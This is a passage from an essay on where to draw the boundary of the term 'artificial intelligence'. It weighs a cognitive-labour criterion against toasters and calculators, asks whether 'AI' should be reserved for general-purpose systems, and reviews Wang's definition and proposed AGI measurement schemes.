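This objection is a bigger problem for definitions like Minsky's than for the cognitive-labour criterion. Someone who defines AI by what requires intelligence probably doesn't expect to include a calculator, whereas Guest includes it on purpose. But the two definitions become the same if "cognitive labour" just means labour that requires intelligence. Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) makes the related complaint that defining general intelligence by "cognitive" tasks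 is circular if those are tasks that require intelligence. Supporters of the criterion can avoid this circularity by pointing to examples of mental work, such as bookkeeping, but they then have to accept whatever closely resembles the examples.

Lukeš prefers something close to Wang's dictionary definition, that AI is whatever AI researchers are trying to make computers do. This definition excludes calculators, and he thinks it explains why the term's meaning has changed over roughly seventy years. But it only helps people who already know who the AI researchers are.

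Grace's examples are more awkward for the criterion, because some of them hardly handle information at all. Besides the toaster, she mentions the self-cleaning oven, which gets very hot, whereas a person cleaning an oven has to look at the dirt, identify it and plan how to remove it. Someone carving a rabbit out of chocolate has to know what rabbits look like and how to move the knife. A rabbit-shaped mould makes that knowledge unnecessary, and Grace thinks nobody would call the mould AI. Her last example is an orange-juice dispenser. A person pouring juice has to recognise the glass and judge where it is, but the dispenser has a button that a glass can press only from a narrow range of positions, all of which put it under the juice.

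Grace argues that people can deal with a problem either by thinking flexibly at the time or by using an inflexible tool that suits it exactly. They usually start with thought, because they can apply it to any problem. A tool takes effort to make, so it is worthwhile only when the same problem keeps coming back. If making the tool takes effort *F* and each use saves *s*, its maker recovers that effort after *F*/*s* uses. For example, a mould that takes as much effort to make as carving fifty chocolate rabbits is not worthwhile for one family's Easter, but it is for a chocolate factory.

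She adds that making toast never strictly required much thought. People could have left many slices at different distances from the fire and eaten the one that came out right. They watched the bread instead because they had more intelligence to spare than bread. When they later automated toasting, they replaced their attention with something that had become cheap, such as metal.

Herbert Simon had described the same choice in 1960. Langlois (2002) reports in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that Simon saw two ways to make a mechanism work in a complex and changing environment. Designers can make the mechanism flexible enough to respond, or they can simplify the environment. Langlois illustrates this with the American West, where the early explorers walked and climbed because human legs can cope with rough ground, while railway companies laid tracks because locomotives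 are extremely effective on prepared ground.

Autor later discussed two similar routes to automating flexible work, which Wladawsky-Berger (2014) summarises as environmental control and machine learning. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) explains that learning machines infer from human examples the rules that people apply but can't state. Toasters and chocolate moulds don't infer anything and, like the railway, work because somebody has removed the variation.

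### Automating thought and removing the need for it

Some readers of Grace's essay replied that a toaster removes the need for cognitive labour rather than automating it. One argued that a machine that automated toasting bread at a fire would have to use information about the bread and the fire to decide where to hold the bread, when to turn it and when to stop. Another suspected that technology had made most human cognitive labour unnecessary, usually by changing the environment.

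Without opening up a machine, one can test whether it automates a judgement. If its behaviour adapts when the circumstances change, it is automating a judgement that a person would otherwise have to make. If it behaves the same way regardless, somebody has set up the task so that no judgement is needed.

| Device | Change in the case | What happens | Automates thought? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster with a timer | The bread is frozen | It heats for the same time | No |
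| Self-cleaning oven | There is much less dirt | It gets just as hot | No |
| Rabbit mould | The customer wants a hare | It produces another rabbit | No |
| Juice dispenser | There is no glass | No juice comes out | Yes, for one small check |
| Printed table of logarithms | The reader needs a different number | The page stays the same and the reader looks elsewhere | No |
| Pocket calculator | The user enters different numbers | It gives a different, correct answer | Yes |
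| Thermostat | The room is colder | The heating comes on | Yes |

Of Grace's examples, only the juice dispenser still qualifies after the readers' reply, and only barely. Its button checks that a glass is there, though any object of the right shape would also press it. The toaster, which narrowly qualified when its timer seemed to take over watching the bread, no longer does, because the timer measures minutes rather than brownness. A toaster with a sensor that stopped the heating when the bread was brown would still qualify.

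The calculator also meets the definition, because its answer depends on the numbers and somebody or something still has to do the sum. The same test includes Babbage's engine, which did the calculating, but excludes de Prony's printed tables, which gave readers results that other people had already calculated.

As Guest also insists, none of this implies that calculators think. *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology* (Dror and Harnad, 2008) argues that people can hand over some cognitive functions to technology that has no mental states and is not itself a "cognizer".

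The readers' distinction is worth adopting because it excludes ovens and chocolate moulds for a principled reason. But it still includes some odd cases, such as the thermostat and the float valve that shuts off the water when a toilet cistern is full, which saves someone from watching the level. Anyone who thought it absurd to count a toaster as AI will probably object to the float valve too.

The distinction also leaves open who did the thinking that a tool makes unnecessary. One reader pointed out that somebody once had to work out the shape of the rabbit mould, and that the mould only saves people from repeating that work. The same reader would find it much harder to deny that a machine was AI if it produced a suitable mould whenever someone asked for one.

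### The thinking in physical work

The criterion also has trouble with work that people call physical. Someone folding a T-shirt has to find the hem in a crumpled heap, notice that the shirt is inside out and adjust their grip as the cloth slips. Little of the difficulty is in lifting the shirt. Drivers and welders also have to keep watching and correcting. Lukeš points out that human strength is feeble compared with even a simple lever, and that people contribute dexterity.

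In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. People now call this *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines and the reverse. Moravec's explanation was that evolution has encoded a billion years of experience in the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement, so people do these things without noticing the difficulty. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he believed it seems hard only because people have not yet mastered it.

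Simon had expected something similar in 1960. According to Langlois, he thought engineers were much further from replacing "the eyes, the hands, and the legs" than from duplicating the brain's problem-solving. (He gave the problem-solving about ten years, which was far too optimistic.)

The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for machines. AI researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing football, or the other way round, such as searching the web. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, like noughts and crosses, or hard for both, like predicting share prices. Someone who ignores those cases will see a strong negative correlation whether or not one exists. The essay adds that people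 cited computer vision as an example of the paradox until deep learning brought a breakthrough in object recognition around 2012.

This is a good reason not to use the paradox to forecast what machines will be able to do. It is a smaller problem for the criterion, which requires only that perception and control take a lot of information processing. Engineers have found plenty of evidence for that while building robots.

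In December 2025, for example, the robotics company Physical Intelligence tried a set of household challenges that Benjie Holson had proposed as a "Robot Olympics". *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company took a model already trained on a wide range of robot data and trained it further on examples of each task, under nine hours' worth in most cases. Its robots folded an inside-out T-shirt, turned a sock inside out and used a key. They succeeded 52 per cent of the time on average. A comparison model without the earlier robot training failed at every task.

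The company attributes the paradox mainly to a shortage of data. Language models learn from what people write, and people don't post instructions for moving an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because they already know how to do it and can't explain it. If that is right, folding laundry was hard to automate because the thinking involved is hard to put into words.

If one nevertheless classes laundry as physical labour, the criterion excludes a robot that folds shirts, a product of recent AI research, but includes a pocket calculator. Few people on any side of the dispute would want that result. Supporters of the criterion can avoid it by counting perception and control as cognitive labour and limiting "physical labour" to supplying force. The laundry robot then counts as AI. A welding robot that repeats a fixed path still doesn't, but one that uses a camera to follow the joint does.

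The drawback of this change is that hardly any human job still counts as purely physical. It also blurs the historical break between machines that replaced muscles and machines that replaced minds. Langlois cites a report that in 1833 a young man and a twelve-year-old child could run four power looms and together make up to twenty times as much cloth as a hand weaver. If the looms had supplied only muscle power, each would still have needed a weaver's constant guidance. Early industrial machinery evidently saved attention as well as effort, though mostly by making the work regular rather than by responding to it.

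### What each repair costs

One response is to accept that a calculator is AI and make distinctions afterwards. Guest calls the first step "full-blown deflation", and then asks whether a technology replaces, enhances or displaces human skills. This keeps the criterion simple, but, as Malcolm predicted, people then need new words for the distinctions they once used "AI" to make. Guest's categories are also based on machines' effect on people, so someone who wants to know whether a machine learns, or how many kinds of task it can do, needs another set.

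Even Guest wants to exclude some tools, such as the saw, partly because the person sawing also contributes labour, often more than the saw's maker did. But an abacus does nothing without a skilled user, and she counts the abacus as AI. A better reason for excluding the saw is that it does none of the measuring or deciding.

Others would require learning. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, takes it as an axiom that anything intelligent can learn, meaning adapt to its environment. A system adapts if its performance tends to improve while the environment stays fairly stable, and if its internal state changes in a certain direction. Xu concludes that a calculator "is not intelligent at all", while a microbe may be intelligent if it can learn. He acknowledges that some people disagree about the calculator because it surpasses humans at something only human minds used to do. He answers that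 skill at solving particular problems is a product of intelligence, not intelligence itself.

This repair excludes the calculator, the toaster and the thermostat, but it also excludes other machines. Xu accepts that a program that solves problems by brute-force search isn't intelligent, however skilled it is. A chess program that only looks ahead through possible moves would therefore not count as AI, although chess was one of AI researchers' favourite problems for decades.

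He also accepts that typical machine-learning systems show intelligence during training but none when people test them afterwards. A protein-structure predictor would stop being intelligent once its training ended. So would a chatbot, unless adjusting to what the user has said counts as learning. Of the eight test machines, only a spam filter that keeps updating itself as users report unwanted messages would still clearly count as intelligent.

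One could relax the rule to require only that a machine *has* learned. The predictor and the chatbot would then count as AI again, but whether a machine is AI would depend on its history. Two spam filters could block the same messages, and only the one whose rules came from examples would be AI. As with Talamàs's definition, people would have to find out how a machine came to work as it does.

Wang's definition of intelligence, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, faces similar complaints. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, recommends giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, to better match how people speak of intelligence in animals and human experts. Patients, for example, judge a surgeon mainly by how the operations go rather than by how fast the surgeon is improving. Stone adds that "adapt to its environment" is hard to interpret without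 several pages of explanation, so the definition is less exact than Wang wants definitions to be.

The remaining fix is to treat being AI as a matter of degree. AI100's 2016 panel put thermostats and cruise control on the same spectrum as Go-playing programs and animal brains. On this view a calculator is AI to a very small degree, which is probably close to what most people would say if pressed. Grant's discussion of borderline cases supports the idea, since the difference between bald men and others is real even though there is no standard test for baldness.

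For ordinary conversation, a spectrum seems the simplest of the three fixes. But legislators, and statisticians counting firms that use AI, need a yes or no answer. They have to choose a cut-off, and a spectrum doesn't determine where it should be.

Even ranking machines is difficult, because the panel named four respects in which they differ. To combine them into a single degree *D*, one would need something like

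*D* = *w*<sub>1</sub> × scale + *w*<sub>2</sub> × speed + *w*<sub>3</sub> × autonomy + *w*<sub>4</sub> × generality,

where each *w* is a weight that somebody has to choose. A thermostat runs for months without anyone touching it, while a calculator works faster but waits for someone to press its keys. The thermostat comes out ahead if autonomy has enough weight, and the calculator does if speed has. The panel didn't propose any weights. Someone who puts nearly all the weight on generality will rank even an unbeatable chess program close to the calculator and far below a chatbot.

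## The case for reserving "AI" for general-purpose systems

People who put that much weight on generality sometimes say the chess program isn't AI at all, rather than just ranking it low. They reserve the term for general-purpose systems, which can take on new kinds of tasks without being rebuilt.

People mostly express this view in passing. In June 2025, for instance, a reader of the linguistics blog Language Log commented on the post *"AI" == "vehicle"?* that an "actually intelligent" device could answer questions and do a wide range of tasks, as people can. The reader added that translation software can't work outside translation. The topic page *Artificial Intelligence* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, says some writers use "AI" to mean human-level AI, and calls this imprecise.

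Neither is a worked-out defence, but one can build a fairly strong case from scattered remarks. It draws on what the field's founders wanted, the mistakes people make when one word covers both a spam filter and a chatbot, the exact names that narrow systems already have, and how people have used the term since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

### What the founders were trying to build

In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) wrote that "all the early workers in AI took human level as the goal", and that AI as an industrial technology with limited goals came along only in the 1970s. Newell and Simon, for example, called one of their early programs the General Problem Solver. It treated any problem as turning one expression into another by permitted steps. Simon said in 1957 that machines would, in "a visible future", handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. In 1976 he and Newell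 still defined "general intelligent action" by the scope of human action. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks the goal of human-level intelligence drew most researchers into the field for its first sixty years.

The General Problem Solver never came close to that range. Two large government programmes of the 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American Strategic Computing Program, also failed to reach their declared goals. According to Wang, mainstream researchers then turned to practical problems and single cognitive functions, and for a long time serious people avoided the phrase "thinking machine". Funding also favoured practical work. Nilsson (2010) recalls in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* that when he proposed general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, possible sponsors asked him exactly what the robot would do, and "general purpose" seldom satisfied them.

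Some of the field's leading figures complained. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) described a shift from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", which are highly competent in one small area. He hoped for a return to general programs that would use the specialised ones as tools, as people do. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy wrote that slow progress had led many "to mistakenly redefine AI", sometimes in ways that ruled out human-level AI by leaving parts of the job to people. He also wrote, in the abstract of a 1998 lecture, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, that accepting such redefinitions holds back progress, "especially by students".

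McCarthy was thinking of one part of the job, deciding what is relevant. He illustrated it with a physics exam that asks students to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected method is to compare the air pressure at the top and bottom. But a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for being told the height. Nobody can list in advance everything a person needs to know to mark these answers. McCarthy thought almost all AI programs worked instead in a "bounded" situation, where a person had decided beforehand which facts could matter. A spam filter works in such a situation because its designers decided that it would deal only with messages.

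McCarthy's contrast gives defenders of the restriction a better basis than a count of tasks. But he and Nilsson wanted their colleagues to return to the original work, and neither proposed withholding the word from narrow systems. Nilsson lists barcode-reading microwave ovens and self-adjusting washing machines under the heading "AI at Home", conceding only that they may not be "full AI". *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) defines AI for lay readers as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines", a definition that doesn't mention breadth. McCarthy also recommended that researchers study "Drosophilas", small domains that reveal how intelligence works, much as geneticists study fruit flies.

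Later researchers may also reject the founders' goal. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford did, arguing that "there is no shortage of humans" and that human level may be too modest a target because programs already outperform people in many areas. Nilsson replied that employers will always want machines that cost less than staff, and scientists will always want models of the brain. He is probably right that the goal will survive. That makes general ability a central aim of the field, but it doesn't settle which machines people should call AI.

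### How "AI" came to need an adjective

Researchers who still wanted to pursue the original goal needed a name for it, but "strong AI" already had a different meaning. The philosopher John Searle introduced the contrast between strong and weak AI in 1980 to separate two claims about minds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, weak AI is the claim that machines can act intelligently, while strong AI is the claim that such actions can be real intelligence and that some computation is thought. The distinction doesn't depend on how many tasks a machine can do. A machine that played only chess would vindicate strong AI if it really thought about its moves, but one that did every human job without thinking would not.

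Other writers soon used "weak AI" for aids to human thinking and "strong AI" for machines with human-level abilities. The EA Forum's *Artificial Intelligence* now calls "strong AI" ambiguous because it can mean AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel tells the story of the replacement. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book whose working title was *Real AI*. He thought this too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The name also echoed "general intelligence", the psychologists' term for whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel didn't love it, but liked it better than the other suggestions, and it became the book's title.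 (He dates the book to 2005, while Wang's reference list has 2007.)

A few years later Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the term in a 1997 article on future technology and its dangers, before Legg also came up with it and Goertzel spread it. Gubrud meant systems that could replace human brains in work ranging from running a mine to planning a battle.

The change of title matters for the dispute because "Real AI" would have implied that everything else was not AI, whereas "artificial general intelligence" allows for artificial intelligence that isn't general. The people with the best reason to reserve "AI" for general-purpose systems gave up that claim, apparently to avoid a quarrel. Wang, who was one of them, writes that an old dream needed "a new brand" because "AI" no longer meant what it used to mean.

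IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* also credits Goertzel with the term "narrow AI", which he contrasted with AGI. The term is like "acoustic guitar", which nobody needed to say until there were electric guitars. Calling a chess program "narrow AI" rather than simply "AI" completed the concession, because the program still counted as AI.

Goertzel also conceded a weakness in the word "general", writing that "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general". New Savanna (2022), a blog that quotes him at length, concludes that AGI was an aspirational term rather than a technical one. Any attempt to reserve "AI" for general-purpose systems has the same problem. Nothing, people included, would meet a standard of total generality, and setting a lower standard requires deciding how to measure generality and then how much is enough.

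### If "vehicle" were the only word

The argument from mistaken inferences doesn't depend on history. Its best-known illustration is in *AI Snake Oil*, where the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine a world in which "vehicle" is the only word for anything that moves people around, from bikes to spacecraft. People there argue furiously about whether vehicles are good for the environment, without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. Fraud is common, and after a breakthrough in rocketry, customers ask their vehicle dealers when the faster models will arrive.

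Narayanan and Kapoor think the term "AI" has created the same problem in the real world. ChatGPT and the software banks use to assess loan applicants have little in common in how they work, who uses them and how they fail. Narayanan told VentureBeat that rapid progress in one type of AI might imply nothing about another.

The mistake can harm people. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program that predicted an 85-year-old American patient would be ready to leave care after seventeen days. By then she was in severe pain and couldn't push a walker without help, but her insurer stopped paying. Someone who has seen a chatbot explain tax law may more readily trust a program like that if both are called "AI".

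So the analogy supports the premise that one noun for very different machines misleads people, but it doesn't support reserving the noun. Once the people in the imagined world have words like "bike" and "truck", they can keep "vehicle" for the whole class, as English speakers do, rather than restrict it to trucks. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more words, and they still call both kinds of system AI.

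Narayanan and Kapoor also draw a different line, between generative AI, which produces text or images, and predictive AI, which forecasts what will happen to people. An image generator is generative but does only one family of tasks, so reserving "AI" for general-purpose systems would exclude it along with the loan software. A general-purpose system can also make predictions about people. Narayanan and Kapoor describe three defendants who look identical on paper, although one is deeply remorseful, one was arrested by mistake and one is eager to finish the crime. A chatbot given only that paperwork couldn't tell them apart either.

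The reader who commented on Language Log made better use of the analogy, writing that true intelligence would be "all 'vehicles' at once". If one machine does many jobs, "What can AI do?" becomes a sensible question, because the answer no longer depends on which of many unrelated products the speaker means. The reader denied that the software of 2025 was like this, but chatbots were by then writing code, translating and answering questions on most subjects, so they came closer than the reader allowed. Even if "AI" were reserved for general-purpose systems, people could draw some wrong conclusions from the word, because a system that writes good essays may be poor at planning a delivery route.

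### Exact names and everyday speech

Narrow systems don't need the label "AI" because they have more informative names. The name "spam filter" describes what the software does, so hardly anyone would be worse informed if people stopped calling it AI.

But "chatbot" and "large language model" are also exact names, so this argument alone would mean dropping "AI" altogether. To justify reserving the term for general-purpose systems, one must also argue that the word should be kept for something and that these systems need it most because their class has no short name of its own.

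In ordinary speech, "AI" may already be coming to mean general-purpose systems. In a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, quoted by Language Log, Rodney Brooks observes that people now use "AI" as if it referred to "a single thing". He adds that the generative AI boom is perhaps most people's first introduction to AI. For them, a chatbot is the obvious example of AI.

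Brooks was giving an expert's impression, not a count. The example of AI that people think of first can also change without changing what they count as AI, just as penguins are birds even though few people think of them first. Another reader of the same post listed image generators, speech software and programs that look for cancer in scans, all of which people routinely call AI. People now seem to associate the term mainly with general systems while still applying it to narrow ones.

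### Wang's stricter rule

Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, which respondents to one survey rated above its rivals, would exclude still more. "Insufficient" refers to the problems the system faces, and it breaks down into three conditions:

- **Finite.** The system has limited speed and memory and has to manage them itself.
- **Real-time.** New tasks can arrive at any moment, and a late answer may be worthless.
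- **Open.** Nobody restricts what the system may be told or asked to do, as long as it can take in the message.

Adapting means using past experience to predict what is coming and decide where to direct limited effort. It has to happen within one system's lifetime, so the evolution of a species doesn't count. A system that adjusts sensibly to its past experience has adapted even if the future turns out differently than it predicted.

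Wang contrasts this with computation in the textbook sense, where a programmer specifies which output belongs to each input, finds a procedure that produces it, and runs the procedure. One can write the difference as

*a* = *f*(*p*)  versus  *A* = *F*(*P*).

On the left, a single answer *a* depends on a single problem *p*. A calculator gives 56 for 7 × 8 regardless of its history. On the right, *A* is everything the system has done and *P* is everything it has experienced, so its response to today's problem may depend on last year's. Wang locates intelligence in *F*. In his view, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", which he finds in animal instinct and most software.

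Wang says that in a stable environment a fixed procedure is usually simpler and more efficient than an intelligent one, so withholding the label "AI" from ordinary programs isn't meant as an insult to them. His own system, NARS, starts with very few skills and is supposed to acquire more. He advises against using it where a designer already has a good solution.

Wang's rule therefore requires the ability to learn new skills rather than a wide range of existing ones. A machine with ten thousand fixed skills would be general-purpose but would fail his test because it couldn't learn another. Openness does require some breadth, but the system can acquire it over time. Wang doesn't insist that others adopt his definition. He believes that AI is several research fields sharing one name for historical reasons, that none of their working definitions is the correct one, and that researchers may use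 "AI" as they like if they say what they mean.

### The replies to Wang

In one of a set of responses published in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, Stone agrees that people coined "AGI" to distinguish their work from narrower research, but he sees no need for the separation because the field can contain both. He expects the field to need many working definitions, and different ones as tools improve. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to tell researchers what to work on. It is less helpful to members of the public who want to know what "AI" on a product label means, because a field can tolerate a range of meanings that would make a label useless.

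Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, accept much of Wang's definition but think it leaves out two kinds of intelligent being. The first, the Resilient Expert, has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it never runs short. Bees, for example, navigate by landmarks, the sun, the polarisation of light on cloudy days and a running track of their own movements, so they rarely lack what they need to find their way. The second, the Fragile Genius, is brilliant at one thing and helpless elsewhere, like a composer of dazzling symphonies who can't reliably get fed or dressed.

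Wang had already said that his scarcity condition applies to a system's overall situation, not to each task. This answers the bee example, since a bee may run short in other ways. Crosby and Shevlin reply that one can imagine an expert with plentiful knowledge in every domain, and that it would be odd to call such a being unintelligent. That seems right, and it counts against making scarcity part of the definition.

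The Fragile Genius bears more directly on narrow AI. If a composer who can do only one thing is intelligent, perhaps a chess program is too. But the composer presumably also talks, recognises friends and remembers last summer, a breadth of ability that no chess program approaches. Crosby and Shevlin argue more convincingly that most people are Fragile Geniuses, because without modern technology and shared knowledge they would struggle to find food or treat an injury. Human generality depends heavily on outside help, so it would be unfair to demand that a machine manage without any.

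In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Rapaport (2020) objects that Wang defines only "intelligence", not "artificial". He would replace both words and define AI as *computational cognition*, the branch of computer science that studies how much of cognition is computable. He uses "cognition" broadly, to include perception, memory, language, planning, emotion and more. A program that does only one of these still helps show how much of cognition is computable, so his definition includes narrow work.

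Rapaport also disputes the contrast with computation. AI researchers have always used heuristics, and he defines a heuristic for a problem *p* as an algorithm for some other problem *p*′ whose solution is good enough for *p*. In chess, *p* might be finding the best move in the whole game, and *p*′ finding the move that looks best ten turns ahead according to a rough score. The program follows a fixed procedure, yet it can choose a move without having time to solve *p*. Wang can accept this, because he admits that every computer ultimately runs algorithms. He would still object that the chess program doesn't change how it plays after losing.

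Wang also worries that separate solutions to separate functions will never add up to a mind. Rapaport suggests that a central system could coordinate separate modules, and notes that fragmentation hasn't seriously held back mathematics or physics. But that comparison isn't very reassuring for someone who wants to build a mind, because nobody needs to combine the branches of mathematics into one working machine.

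### Chess programs, and the price of an adjective

The most obvious objection to the restriction is that it excludes most of the field's own history. Neither Deep Blue nor AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, would count as AI, although IBM lists both as AI systems that outperform all humans at one task.

Defenders can reply by separating the field from its products. Aeronautical engineers build wind tunnels, which are not aircraft. Chess programs, which McCarthy compared to the fruit flies used in genetics, could likewise be part of AI research without being AIs. This reply is consistent, and it would let historians of AI keep writing about chess. But it implies that AI researchers spent about half a century producing hardly any AI. Some of the founders might at times have agreed, but that isn't how people ordinarily use the term.

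The other main objection is that an adjective can make the same distinction. "General-purpose AI" names the systems for which the restriction would reserve "AI", without changing the meaning of other terms. European Union law already uses the term "general-purpose AI model". Dahlgren, who starts from the vehicle story in *AI is not AI is not AI*, recommends naming the kind of AI but finds long descriptors annoying in conversation. She also notes that the categories overlap, since Anthropic's chatbot Claude is both a language model and a product of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. She keeps "artificial intelligence" as the generic term because people need one.

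Defenders of the restriction can correctly point out that people who mean "general-purpose AI" will shorten it to "AI", listeners will think of a chatbot, and the bad inferences will return. But careless speakers could also ignore a rule reserving "AI" for general-purpose systems, and so could sellers. A company that benefits from calling its loan-scoring software AI would benefit even more if the word implied general ability, so without enforcement the restriction could make the label more tempting to misuse.

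### Trying the restriction on the eight machines

| Machine | Many unrelated kinds of task? | Intelligent by Wang's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Abacus | No | No |
| Pocket calculator | No, only arithmetic | No, the same keys always give the same answer |
| Toaster | No | No |
| Welding robot | No, an engineer programs each new path | No |
| Chess program | No | No, it accepts nothing but chess positions |
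| Spam filter | No | No, it may keep learning, but only about mail |
| Protein-structure predictor | No | No, its abilities are fixed once training ends |
| Chatbot | Yes | Doubtful, it accepts almost any request but may learn little from them |

Only the chatbot counts as AI under the restriction, whereas the cognitive-labour criterion included seven of the eight machines. Wang's definition may exclude even the chatbot. He wrote in 2019 that deep learning had trouble learning incrementally from new data. A chatbot whose underlying model stays the same between updates has that limitation, except for what it picks up within a conversation or from stored notes.

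If a narrow definition of AI covers one of eight machines and a broad definition covers seven, learning that a machine is AI conveys log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits under the narrow definition and 0.19 under the broad one. The reverse holds for learning that a machine is *not* AI. Averaged over the eight machines, both definitions convey 0.54 bits. The case for the narrow definition therefore can't rest on exclusivity alone. The definition has to pick out a difference that people care about more, and breadth of ability is a good candidate for someone wondering which jobs a machine could do next.

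The breadth requirement needs more careful wording, though. A smartphone plays chess, filters mail and translates menus without being rebuilt between tasks. The requirement excludes it only if installing a new program counts as rebuilding. But a chatbot may pass a sum to a calculator program or a chess position to a chess program, much as Nilsson hoped general systems would, and it is not obvious whether the result is one general-purpose system or a collection of narrow ones with a conversational interface.

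## Whether narrow and general systems can be told apart

Reserving "AI" for general-purpose systems works only if people can tell which systems those are. Smartphones and chatbots that pass sums to a calculator program are hard to classify.

Some people distinguish narrow from general systems by counting the kinds of task a system can do. Others look at how well it learns new tasks, or estimate how much human work it could take over. These measures can give different results for the same system.

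### Counting tasks

It is hard to count the tasks a system can do because nobody has settled what one task is. Answering an email could be a single task or four: reading it, judging the sender's mood, checking a calendar and writing a reply. A pocket calculator can add any two eight-digit numbers, which makes thousands of trillions of different sums, yet people regard this as one task. People can therefore make the same system look general or narrow by choosing how finely to divide its tasks.

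The best-known scheme of this type is "Levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) explains that they modeled it on the standard levels of driving automation and rated systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a set threshold.

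*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists performance thresholds for levels of AGI. A "competent" AGI matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "expert" AGI the 90th, and a "virtuoso" AGI the 99th. A "superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. On this scale, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was virtuoso but narrow. The leading systems of around 2024 were only "emerging AGI", the level below competent.

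Morris and colleagues rate performance and generality separately, so a system can be described as excellent but narrow, or as mediocre but broad. However, they gave performance six levels and generality only two, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five levels of generality instead. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" level between the original two. Extra levels help with borderline cases, but each one adds another boundary to define.

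The word "most" is a bigger difficulty, because checking whether a system can do most tasks requires a list of tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later framework, starts from a taxonomy of human cognition. It argues that existing tests neither cover all of human cognition nor compare machines with people carefully enough.

### Skill and learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, with more credit for tasks that differ more from those it has already met. He calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence" and thinks a list of skills, however long, is the wrong thing to look at, because a developer with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can build a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but can hardly generalise.

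A much simplified version of his measure, for one new task, is

efficiency = skill gained / (built-in knowledge + experience).

Suppose two programs with the same negligible knowledge of a card game learn to play it. One wins 90 per cent of its games after 10,000 rounds of practice, and the other wins 60 per cent after 20 rounds. The first is the better player, but it gained 0.009 percentage points per round, while the second gained 3. The second therefore scores higher on Chollet's measure of learning efficiency. Since efficiency has no natural cut-off, *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) concludes from a definition of this kind that general intelligence is a scale rather than something a system either has or lacks.

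This captures something that counting misses, but it is hard to apply to a language model. The model has been trained on a large share of everything people have written, so a tester can rarely be sure that a task is new to it. Chollet therefore designed puzzles that nobody would have practised, and these grew into a series of tests called ARC-AGI. The newest, ARC-AGI-3, stopped being a useful test in September 2026. OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score on it as 99.9 per cent.

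According to the software company MindStudio, the team behind the test called Astra's success at unfamiliar puzzles a step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence. MindStudio adds that OpenAI tested Astra with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, and compared it with older models tested under less favourable conditions. This difference casts more doubt on the comparison than on Astra's score. The better reason for caution is that the puzzles are all of one broad type. A system that learns new puzzles quickly may not be quick to learn how to run a shop, so testers still have to decide which new tasks to include.

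### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, it uses the list of human mental abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed that list by giving people many different tests and using statistics to group the tests on which the same people tend to do well.

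The result is ten domains worth ten points each, so a system with 100 points is an AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
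| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain divides into narrower abilities that are scored separately. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, for planning and for working out what other people know. It got half marks for induction, and none for a card-sorting task in which the player must infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". It also got zero for memory storage, meaning that it couldn't reliably retain new information, such as the ending of a novel draft someone had shown it the day before. Anyone can grade a system by hand against the descriptions, using the best tests available at the time rather than a fixed set of questions.

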